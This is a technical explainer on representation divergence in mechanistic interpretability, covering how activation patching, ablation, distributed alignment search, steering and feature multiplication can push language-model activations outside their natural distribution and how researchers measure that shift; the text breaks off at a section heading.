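# Representation divergence: when causal interventions put neural networks into unnatural internal states

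## What activation patching tests, and what counts as a natural state

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate vectors. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those vectors encode and how the network computes with them. Its main experimental method is the causal intervention, in which a researcher changes one of the vectors during a run and observes the output. Representation divergence occurs when no real input would have produced the changed vector. The network still produces an output, since its arithmetic works on any vector, and that output may well be the one the researcher expected. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from such an output about how the network normally works.

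### One prompt and one patch

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys near the cabinet". A competent language model continues it with "are", because the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. If one word changes, so that the prompt is "The key near the cabinet", the model continues with "is". The network must register whether the subject is singular or plural somewhere between input and output, and a researcher wants to know where and how.

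The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which for simple English are mostly whole words, and assigns each token a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, so information about "keys" reaches the later words. An activation, or internal state, is the value of the stream at one layer and one position for one input. The layer and position together are called a site.

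A small model's residual stream may hold several hundred numbers, and a large model's tens of thousands. The individual numbers need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for meaningful directions in the space rather than meaningful coordinates.

At the last position, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the score of "is" minus the score of "are". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most among the common ones because it cancels out anything that raises both scores equally and registers partial effects that do not yet change the top answer. However, a patch that merely damages the model tends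 to lower the score of whichever verb was ahead, which looks like progress towards the other verb. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the last token of the subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

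Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher first runs the source prompt, "The key near the cabinet", and saves its states, then runs the target prompt, "The keys near the cabinet", as a baseline. In the third run, the researcher uses the target prompt again but replaces the state at a chosen site with the saved one, and the later layers compute from the patched state. Suppose the logit difference is −3 for "keys" and +3 for "key". Swapping the whole input changes it by 6, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call the total effect in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If a patch at the position of "keys", a few layers up, brings the difference to +2, its effect is 5 and the predicted verb changes from plural to singular. The effect is 1 less than the total because, by that layer, the states at "near", "the" and "cabinet" already contain some information about the plural, which the patch doesn't replace.

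### The interventions

In the formulas below, h is the state in the target run, s is the state at the same site in the source run, and ĥ is the state the researcher puts in.

| Intervention | New state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | ĥ = s | The full state at "keys" becomes the one from "key" |
| Subspace patching, one direction | ĥ = h + (v·s − v·h)v, where v has length 1 | Only the part along v comes from "key" |
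| Zero ablation | ĥ = 0 | The state at "keys" becomes all zeros |
| Mean ablation | ĥ = average of h(x) over a set of prompts | The state becomes that of an average subject |
| Resample ablation | ĥ = h(x′), with x′ a random prompt | The state comes from some unrelated prompt |
| Mean-difference patching | ĥ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₂) | The average singular state minus the average plural one, added at strength α |
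| Steering | ĥ = h + αv | Any chosen vector, added at strength α |
| Rescaling a feature | ĥ = h + (c − 1)zd | One dictionary unit, with value z and direction d, multiplied by c |

Whole-state patching involves no training and inserts a vector that the network computed on a real prompt. Subspace patching, in the form given in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), produces a hybrid vector, with the part along v from "key" and the rest from "keys". Each part has occurred on a real input, but the combination may never have. For a subspace of several dimensions, the formula becomes ĥ = h + PPᵀ(s − h), where the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied the one-direction version to similar sentence pairs ("The author near the senators" against "The authors near the senators") and compared ways of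 choosing v, from the difference between class averages to full training.

Ablation serves a different purpose. The researcher removes a site's contribution and measures how much worse the model becomes, but something has to replace that contribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies how specific the parts identified as responsible for a task are to that task, uses zero ablation and concedes that zero is "an arbitrary value to the model". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of a replacement. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, either by imitating a different input or by clashing with the rest of the state in a way that never came up in training. To gauge spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the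 model least. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the loss under this constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. All four methods remove the same information about the input, so the extra loss under the other three must come from spoofing.

Mean-difference patching and steering use the same arithmetic but get the vector from different sources. Both add a fixed amount regardless of the current state, and the researcher sets the strength, α. The formula doesn't limit α to levels that real inputs reach. Liu and Chen, for instance, test values up to 5.

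The last row of the table depends on a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that encodes a state using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the state from them. Researchers often assume that such a unit, or a direction, represents one property of the input, and call it a feature. If the rebuilding step is linear, multiplying a unit's value z by c shifts the state by (c − 1)z along that unit's direction d. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that used multipliers of up to 15.

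### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace to use in subspace patching. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network implements a hypothesis written as a small program. In the running example, the program has one intermediate variable, the number of the subject, and one rule, which gives "is" for singular and "are" for plural.

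1. Run both prompts and record h and s at the chosen site.
2. Multiply each by a rotation matrix R, which expresses the same state in new coordinates.
3. Replace a fixed set of the new coordinates of h, say the first one, with those of s.
4. Rotate back, put the result into the target run and let the model finish.
5. Compare the output with what the program gives when its variable takes the source's value, here "is". Adjust R by gradient descent to make that output more probable, leaving the model's own weights frozen, and repeat over many pairs.

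The swap can be written as ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRs], where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros for the rest. The training loss is the average of −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability the patched model gives to the predicted output c. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap.

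The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the hypothesis's prediction. Each pair scores either 0 or 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that IIA thresholds the logit difference, so a patch that barely changes the verb to "is" counts the same as one that moves the logit difference far beyond what the real "key" prompt produces.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. On inputs (1, 1), the hidden state is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output is true. On (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94), and the output is false. Copying the first hidden number from the first run into the second gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to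 1.54, so the output stays false. If that number represented the first input, the output would have become true. Undoing the rotation before swapping makes the patch work for every pair of inputs.

In a larger experiment, they trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, against 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. They also ran DAS on untrained, random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA at all when the hidden layers were small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. With enough spare dimensions, DAS can therefore raise IIA even where training has produced no mechanism.

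### Which states count as natural

The natural distribution at a site is the distribution of activations that the network produces there on a stated set of real inputs. Its support is, roughly, the region those activations can occupy. If an intervention produces a state outside this region, that state is a divergent representation.

In the AND network, for example, the four possible inputs give four hidden states, which make up the whole support: (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). The successful patch produced exactly (0.60, 1.28), while the failed patch produced (0.60, 0.94), which is outside the support and therefore divergent. If the network also accepted fractions, the inputs (0.88, 0.68) would produce (0.60, 0.94), and that state would be natural. Whether a state counts as natural therefore depends on which inputs are allowed, even when the network and the state stay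 the same.

The same issue arises in language models, where nobody can list all the inputs. Liu and Chen build their agreement prompts from 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions. A state that none of those prompts produces can still be ordinary for some sentence in a novel or a recipe. Adding inputs can only enlarge the support, so a claim that a state is unnatural means little until the researcher specifies the set of inputs. In practice, researchers also have only a finite sample, so they have to estimate the edge of the support.

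For a stricter comparison, Grant and colleagues ask whether the patched state falls within the support for the class that the patch targets. After a patch meant to make the subject singular, they would compare the result with states from singular prompts, and a state typical of plural prompts would count as divergent. Whole-state patching passes this test at the patched site because s comes from a singular prompt. A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method describes the swapped-in values as ones that the network realises "on some other actual input". The layers above may still receive a new combination of states, because the patched position now represents "key" while the later positions hold traces of "keys".

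### Three kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Suppose a patch at "keys" makes the model write "is". A researcher might conclude that patching this site can change the output, or that the site carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or might make the natural-mechanism claim that the network uses this direction to choose the verb when it reads real sentences.

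Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose keeping such claims apart by stating the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. For the first claim, it is the average change in logit difference, over specified prompts, when the researcher applies a specified intervention. The second claim is more ambiguous. It may mean only that a classifier could read singular or plural off the state, which is a correlation, or that the verb changes when the state at this site, and nothing else, comes from the other prompt. For the third claim, the estimand has to be how much of the difference between the real, unmodified "key" and "keys" runs passes through this direction, by steps that occur in those runs. Patching alone does not determine this. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch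 shows that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not whether it is necessary or whether other components could do the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than wrong results.

Only the third claim plainly assumes that the intervened state is realistic. A state that never occurs on real inputs is a problem for that claim because the later layers may handle it in a way they never handle real sentences. The second claim is less clear-cut, since an ablation that breaks agreement may have removed the subject's number or may have given the later layers misleading input. Someone who just wants the model to write "is" can use any vector that works. Grant and colleagues observe that researchers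 often assume realism without testing it.

Researchers take three positions on what divergence means for causal interventions. The first is that unnatural states undermine claims about natural mechanisms, because they can activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on real inputs. The second is that much divergence is harmless, since it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and that some of it is even informative. Grant and colleagues give arguments for both and hold that the harm depends on the claim. Tanyel and Ayvaz take a third position and blame the training objective. Methods such as DAS usually reward a larger effect on the output, so they find directions with stronger effects than the network itself produces, regardless of the distance from natural states. The three positions differ on whether any check can distinguish a sound result from a misleading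 one when both give the expected answer, and on whether researchers can keep interventions natural without losing what they set out to test.

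## How far common interventions move activations

All three positions assume that interventions take activations out of the natural distribution. There is a geometric reason to expect this whenever a method combines parts of two states. Shifts measured in several models range from about the size of ordinary variation between prompts to dozens of times larger.

### Why a mixture of two natural states can be unnatural

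Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026, oral) begin with an example in which a site has only two coordinates and the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. With the centre as the origin, let the source state be the rightmost point, (r, 0), and the target state the topmost, (0, r). A patch that copies the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the target gives (r, r), which lies √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc. Each coordinate value occurs in natural states, but one coordinate can reach r only when the other is zero, and the patch breaks that dependence.

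Their appendix proves a general version. Let M be the set of natural states, and call M patch-closed if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member. The theorem is that M is patch-closed exactly when

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

where Iᵢ is the set of values that coordinate i takes somewhere in M. In other words, every value of each coordinate has to occur together with every combination of values of the others.

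If M has this form, a patch only exchanges one allowed value for another, so the result stays in M. Conversely, if no patch ever leaves M, then M contains every combination (t₁, …, t_d) in which each tᵢ is the i-th coordinate of some natural state. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state whose first coordinate is t₁, patching in the second coordinate of a natural state that has t₂ there, and so on. Each patch stays in M, so the final state is in M too. If M is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, each Iᵢ is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Some patches therefore leave M if it is a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box.

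The AND network described earlier fits this result. Its four natural states form a tilted square, and undoing the rotation turns that square into {0, 1} × {0, 1}, a product of two sets.

The same reasoning applies to the subspaces that DAS learns. Swaps in a subspace always produce natural states only if every natural value inside the subspace occurs with every natural value outside it. For grammatical number, every state that a plural subject can produce would need a counterpart that differs only in being singular. Some English nouns, such as "scissors", have no ordinary singular, so this condition probably fails for some states even when DAS finds the right direction.

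The theorem guarantees only that some pair of natural states and some choice of coordinates produce a patch outside the set of natural states. How often patches land outside, and how far, depends on the set's shape. If a researcher draws both states uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of patches land outside it. If the natural states lie only on the rim, almost all patches land off the rim. In a ball of 4,096 dimensions, swapping half of the coordinates puts roughly half of the patches outside, but typically by less than 1% of the radius. The theorem also does not imply that landing outside is harmful, since that depends on how later layers process the state.

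### Seven ways to measure the distance

One test of whether an intervened state is natural is whether any prompt would produce it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered states almost never pass this test. Prompts are countable, so the natural states at a site are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of them has probability zero of landing exactly on another. Even a vector built to match another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next. Tiny vectors fail the test as surely as huge ones, so it is more useful to measure how far a state lies from the natural ones.

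In the formulas below, ĥ is the intervened state, h is the original state, and x₁, …, xₙ are a sample of natural states.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and norm ratio | ĥ·h / (‖ĥ‖‖h‖) and ‖ĥ‖ / ‖h‖ | How far the state turned, and how much longer or shorter it became |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | minᵢ ‖ĥ − xᵢ‖ | Distance to the closest natural state in the sample |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((ĥ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ĥ − μ)) | Distance from the natural mean μ, scaled by the natural covariance Σ |
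| Local-PCA residual | minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(ĥ − xᵢ)‖ | Distance from the flat surface that best fits xᵢ and its neighbours, where Pᵢ projects onto that surface |
| Local linear reconstruction error | min over w of ‖ĥ − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ‖, with Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 | What remains after rebuilding ĥ from its nearest neighbours |
| Kernel density score | −log[(1/(n·bᴰ)) Σᵢ exp(−‖ĥ − xᵢ‖²/2b²)] | How sparse the sample is around ĥ, in D dimensions, at a smoothing width b |
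| Earth mover's distance | min over γ of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − ĥⱼ‖ | The least work needed to move one cloud of states onto the other, where γᵢⱼ is the share moved from xᵢ to ĥⱼ |

Each measure misses some kinds of divergence, and most of these failures can be illustrated with a ring. Suppose the natural states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, as they might be for a property that repeats, such as the day of the week. No natural state lies near the centre.

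Nearest-neighbour distance correctly gives the centre a score of 1, but it treats all directions alike. If natural states vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.01 in another, a shift of 1 is routine along the first and far outside the natural range along the second, yet the two shifts can get similar scores. The measure also depends on the sample, since a rare but real input gets a high score when the sample contains nothing like it.

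Mahalanobis distance corrects for differences in scale between directions but treats the natural states as a single ellipsoid. If the natural states are spread evenly around a ring, the ring's centre is their mean, so it scores zero, which is better than every natural state. Estimating the covariance matrix Σ also requires more states than dimensions. Liu and Chen avoid this by measuring distance in the 200 directions of greatest variance, then adding a term for the part of the state outside those directions, scaled by the smallest variance they kept.

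The local-PCA residual has the opposite weakness to nearest-neighbour distance, because it ignores movement along the surface. The point (1, 5) is more than 4 units from the ring, but its residual is zero because it lies on the line that touches the ring at (1, 0). Multiplying a feature far beyond its usual value may also give a misleadingly low residual. In Liu and Chen's experiments, however, the two measures performed almost identically, probably because the experiments used 30 neighbours, which span at most 29 directions out of hundreds or thousands, so nearly all of the distance ends up in the residual.

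Local linear reconstruction can fail more completely. Its weights may be negative, so any three points on the ring can reproduce any point in the plane exactly. On a line, neighbours at 1 and 2 with weights −8 and 9 reproduce a state at 10. Grant and colleagues add a small stabilising term, which discourages such extreme weights but doesn't rule them out.

The kernel density score depends heavily on the smoothing width b. With b = 1, the estimated density is higher at the centre than on the ring. With a very small b, only the closest sample matters, so the score is effectively a function of nearest-neighbour distance.

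Earth mover's distance (EMD) compares whole sets of states, so it can increase when an intervention changes their proportions, even if every state is natural. Sending all states to one natural point on the ring gives an EMD of about 1.27, which is larger than the EMD of 1 from sending them all to the empty centre. EMD can also obscure outliers because it is an average. Moving one state in a hundred by 100 units has the same effect on it as moving all of them by 1.

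Cosine and norm ratio fail to detect divergence when all states share a large common component. If the ring lies 100 units from the origin, any two states on it have a cosine above 0.999 and a norm ratio between 0.98 and 1.02, and so do the centre and any state on the ring. This can happen in real networks. In a vision model studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one direction held 96% of the variance. An autoencoder's reconstructions missed only 1.3% of the total variance, but 34% of the variance outside that direction.

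All seven measures are taken only at the site of the intervention. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that successive layers pull a disturbed state back towards natural ones. If so, a large distance at the site could shrink before it affects the answer. A small distance could also grow in later layers, and Liu and Chen found that distance at the site poorly predicted which interventions had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

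### Why the baseline matters

A distance between intervened and natural states means little without a natural-to-natural baseline, which is the same measure computed between unaltered states. Two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart when there are many dimensions. If states follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, two of them are typically √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90 units apart, so an intervened state 90 units from its nearest natural neighbour would be unremarkable.

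Fixed thresholds have the same problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags a patched state when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. In 200 dimensions, a typical state drawn from a Gaussian has a distance of about √200 ≈ 14, so the rule as stated would flag nearly every state, patched or not.

A score below the baseline can also mislead. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the mean lies only about 64 units from each state, closer than any other real state is, yet the distribution almost never produces a state near its mean. Mean ablation, which inserts an average, can therefore score as more natural than real states do.

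For each intervened state, Grant and colleagues take a counterpart, the natural state that the intervention should imitate. They compute the EMD from the original natural sample to the intervened states and use the EMD from the same sample to the counterparts as a baseline. If an intervention turns plural states into singular ones, both distances include the change from plural to singular, so only the excess over the baseline suggests divergence.

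### Random noise against another real word

Researchers worried about unnatural states before they measured distances this way. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of the key words, at three times those vectors' usual spread. The other replaces the key words with similar real ones of the same token length, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". After either corruption, the researcher restores clean activations at one place and observes how much of the original answer returns.

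They tried both noise and replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of several adjacent feed-forward layers at the last word of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16, which looks like evidence that the model retrieves facts there. With replacement, the peak barely stood out. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

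To find out why, they tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to. On 500 clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. When the second "John" was changed to "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads showed the same pattern with the names reversed. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so the noise had evidently done more than remove information about which name was repeated.

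The damage from noise was also harder to undo. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of an earlier group of heads that direct the name movers, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 after replacement and 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. They call their evidence that noise creates unnatural states tentative, and they don't claim that results based on noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recorded attention rather than distance, so the experiment shows that later components worked abnormally but not how far the noise had moved their inputs. They recommend using real replacement words instead of noise wherever possible.

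### Measurements on three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured the distance itself for three methods in wide use.

| Method | Model and layer | Sample | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions | The state that occurs when the swapped item really is in that position |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 reconstructed and 2,000 natural states | The state that went into the autoencoder |
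| Boundless DAS | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, at the layer used in *Interpretability at Scale* | 1,000 patched and 1,000 natural states | A natural state with the variable values the patch should produce |

The mean-difference experiment replicates earlier work on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. In all three cases, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between natural and intervened states exceeded the natural baseline. The intervened states also separate from the natural ones in plots of the two directions of greatest variance. The states diverged even though behavioural accuracy was high.

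The comparison is better evidence that divergence exists than of how large it is. Grant and colleagues present the distances as a bar chart, and an EMD in raw activation units would be hard to interpret anyway. For the mean-difference plot, they chose layer 10, where the excess EMD was lowest, but they note that a low value did not necessarily mean the clouds looked close together. They also note that the result does not by itself invalidate the methods or the conclusions drawn from them.

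Reconstructing a state with an autoencoder changes it even before a researcher edits any feature. If the reconstruction replaces the original state, its error enters the network along with the edit. The error cancels out if the researcher instead adds only the difference that the edit makes, as in the formula for rescaling a feature. Reconstruction error can be severe for some inputs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) divided inputs into quarters by vector length and found that a standard autoencoder's reconstructions of the longest quarter were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. For the other three quarters, the standard autoencoder performed as well as a version designed to avoid the problem. An average over all inputs can therefore hide a group of extremely unnatural states.

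### A check that found natural-sized shifts

Other interventions change activations much less. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, rates its confidence in its own answer with phrases such as "Almost certain". They argue that the model forms the rating at the line break right after the answer and retrieves it when the prompt asks for it. Their evidence comes from interventions at that line break, so they checked whether these had pushed the model's activations outside their normal range.

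Kumaran and colleagues computed cosine similarities and norm ratios for steering, patching and mean ablation at layer 25, where the effects peaked. For patching, they compared the clean state with the corrupted state it replaced. Every cosine was above 0.99, and every norm ratio was between 0.91 and 1.10. As a baseline, they compared natural states with one another across 3,000 trials, and the middle 90% of pairs had cosines from 0.997 or 0.998 to 1.000 and norm ratios from 0.90 to about 1.10. They conclude that the interventions stayed well within the natural range.

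Their figures support this for patching, mean ablation and the weaker steering, which added a vector 6% as long as the state. The stronger steering added a vector 15% as long, and its cosines fell to between 0.992 and 0.995, below the natural 5th percentile. At the line break, it turned the state by up to about 7 degrees, whereas 95% of natural pairs there differ by less than about 3.6 degrees. The figures omit a fourth experiment, which exchanged states between high-confidence and low-confidence trials.

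A cosine above 0.99 is weak evidence on its own because the baseline is narrow. States from thousands of different questions and answers nearly all point the same way, as they would if they shared a large common component. Mean ablation passed easily, with a cosine of 0.999, yet Kumaran and colleagues warn that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence states does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre".

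The control position is more persuasive. The same interventions were applied to the token immediately after the line break, where the shifts were about equally large. In the patching experiment, the cosine between the clean and corrupted states was 0.999 at both positions. Restoring the clean state at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it one token later recovered essentially none (−1.4%). If any disturbance of that size changed the rating, the control should have changed it too, so the comparison rules out generic disruption. It cannot rule out an abnormal response specific to the line break, because later tokens may use that position in a way they don't use the next one.

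Any test that compares the size of a shift with the usual difference between natural states can rule out large departures from the natural distribution, but it can't show that a state lies inside it. In the disc example, the patched point (r, r) is r away from the target, while the source and target are r√2 apart. The shift is smaller than a natural difference, yet the patched point is outside the disc. Subspace patches with perpendicular unit vectors never shift the target by more than the distance between source and target, because copying part of the difference between two states can't move the target further than copying all of it.

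*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged models fail, reports how far its interventions moved activations, in response to Grant and colleagues' call for researchers to disclose divergence. Its standard intervention moved states by 1.5% to 3.6% of their length at layer 3 and by 5.3% to 14.3% at layer 25. These shifts were 0.06 to 0.13 times the natural spread between prompts at the earlier layer and at most 0.60 times at the later one. The comparison with natural spread is more useful, because a shift of 14% of a state's length could be trivial in one model and extreme in another. The study treats stronger versions of the intervention as clearly unnatural and interprets only the order of their effects, not their absolute sizes.

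### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering between concepts such as days of the week. A straight path between two concepts ran far from a surface fitted to natural activations. Following the surface gave outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention.

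In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the length of steering vectors with the size of natural changes in activations. They measured the natural change as the difference in the last token's state between prompts that demonstrate a task correctly and prompts that have the same examples with shuffled answers. They then steered the shuffled prompts with a vector averaged from attention heads that promote the task. For turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen, the effective vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change. For English-to-Spanish translation in Llama, it was 26 times as long. These vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of patching the last token through all the remaining layers.

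When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to natural size, the vectors had little effect in either setting. Copying in the correct prompt's entire state at that one layer produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The natural change at one layer and one token is evidently only a small part of how the model picks up the task, which helps to explain the large ratios. Shih and colleagues also chose the two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios of 77 and 26 are not typical. Even so, the intervention that worked was far outside the natural range in both settings.

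## Multiplying a feature beyond its normal range

Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15, citing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind that study. A multiplier is hard to interpret on its own, because its effect depends on which value the researcher multiplies and on how much of the state the feature makes up.

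### What the experiments multiplied

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the state. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million such features to form hypotheses about how the model reaches its answers, such as that it gets from "Dallas" to the state capital "Austin" through "Texas". They then tested each hypothesis by changing the features in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

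Ameisen and colleagues call their procedure constrained patching:

1. Run the prompt and record the feature values and the feed-forward outputs.
2. Give the chosen features new values and calculate how this changes the feed-forward outputs over a chosen range of layers.
3. Run the model again with the changed outputs fixed throughout that range.
4. Let the feed-forward layers after the range compute freely, but usually keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, as they were in the first run.

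Fixing the outputs prevents double counting. If a researcher instead added the feature's vector at every layer, its effect at layer 2 could alter layer 3, where the researcher would add the vector again.

The two papers describe these multipliers, among others:

| Experiment | What changes | Multiplier | Value multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues: turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym | A group of synonym features | 6 | Their value on a different prompt, which asks for a synonym |
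| Lindsey and colleagues: make the model refuse a disguised request earlier | One "make a bomb" feature, at the word "BOMB" | 10 | Its value at a later word of the same response |
| Ameisen and colleagues: disrupt the completion of an acronym | Groups of features for words and letters | −1 | Their own value at the same place |
| Ameisen and colleagues: the same, for a group with little effect at −1 | One feature for saying a word with "A" in second place | −5 | Its own value at the same place |

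The first two experiments set a feature to a multiple of its value on a reference input. If the feature has value z on the current input and r on the reference input, the intervention moves the state by (cr − z)d, where c is the multiplier and d is the feature's direction. Multiplying the feature's own value would instead move the state by (c − 1)zd, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. Researchers who want to switch on an inactive feature therefore need a reference value from another input, and the same multiplier can produce a large or small change depending on which input they choose.

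Negative multipliers are unnatural in a different way. The transcoder's features can't fall below zero, so no input gives a feature −1 or −5 times its usual value. Ameisen and colleagues use negative values because setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little. The resulting state may still be close to natural ones, since subtracting a small multiple of one direction may change the state very little.

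Freezing the attention patterns creates another mismatch, which the multiplier doesn't measure, because patterns from the original state then move information from the altered one. In one experiment on the disguised request, Lindsey and colleagues set features for the start of a new sentence to zero. The model mostly refused directly when attention was frozen, but kept complying when attention could respond to the change. The earlier refusal, produced by multiplying the "make a bomb" feature by 10, also occurred only when attention could respond. An intervention of the same size can therefore have opposite results depending on what the researcher holds fixed.

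### How a large multiplier changes the rest of the state

Suppose a state has length 100 and a component of 6 along a feature's direction. The rest of the state is perpendicular to that direction and has length √(100² − 6²) ≈ 99.8. If a researcher multiplies the feature by 15, its component becomes 90 and the state's length becomes √(99.8² + 90²) ≈ 134. The cosine between the new state and the original is about 0.78, an angle of almost 39 degrees.

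A normalisation step typically rescales the residual stream to a standard length before an attention or feed-forward layer reads it. In this simplified example, the step divides every component by 1.34, so the components the researcher didn't change shrink by about a quarter. The feature's component also shrinks, from 90 to 67, which makes the effective multiplier about 11.

| Multiplier | Feature's component | Length of state | Cosine with original | Other components after normalisation |
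|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 100 | 0.993 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 12 | 101 | 0.998 | 0.5% smaller |
| 6 | 36 | 106 | 0.96 | 6% smaller |
| 15 | 90 | 134 | 0.78 | 26% smaller |
| 50 | 300 | 316 | 0.37 | 68% smaller |

Multiplying a feature by a large factor thus strengthens that feature and weakens everything else. If the answer changes, the cause may be the feature's meaning or the loss of evidence for the original answer. A researcher can estimate the second effect by adding a vector as long as the original shift, but in an unrelated direction. Here the shift is 84 units long. A perpendicular shift of the same length would increase the state's length to about 131 and weaken the other components almost as much.

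Networks may also use this dilution in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues observe that in many models the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. They relay a conjecture that this lets a layer drown out old information with larger new values instead of deleting it. Some dilution is therefore natural, and the same injected vector has less relative influence in a later layer, where the stream is longer.

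The starting value matters as much as the multiplier. If the component started at 0.5 instead of 6, a 15-fold increase would give 7.5 and leave the cosine above 0.997. Whether 90 is abnormal also depends on how high the feature goes on other inputs. If it sometimes reaches 100, 90 is within its natural range, although the combination of 90 with the rest of this state may never occur.

Multipliers also make it harder to tell which of several features caused an effect. Suppose two features each raise a score by 0.1t when moved by t units, and moving both adds a further 0.01t² because a later layer combines them. At t = 1, the interaction is 5% of the two separate effects combined. At t = 14, it is 70%. In general, if a network responds smoothly, each separate effect at first grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the interaction between two changes grows with the product of their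 sizes. Testing features one at a time may therefore poorly predict the effect of strongly changing a whole group, as most of the circuit-tracing experiments do.

### Clamping a feature

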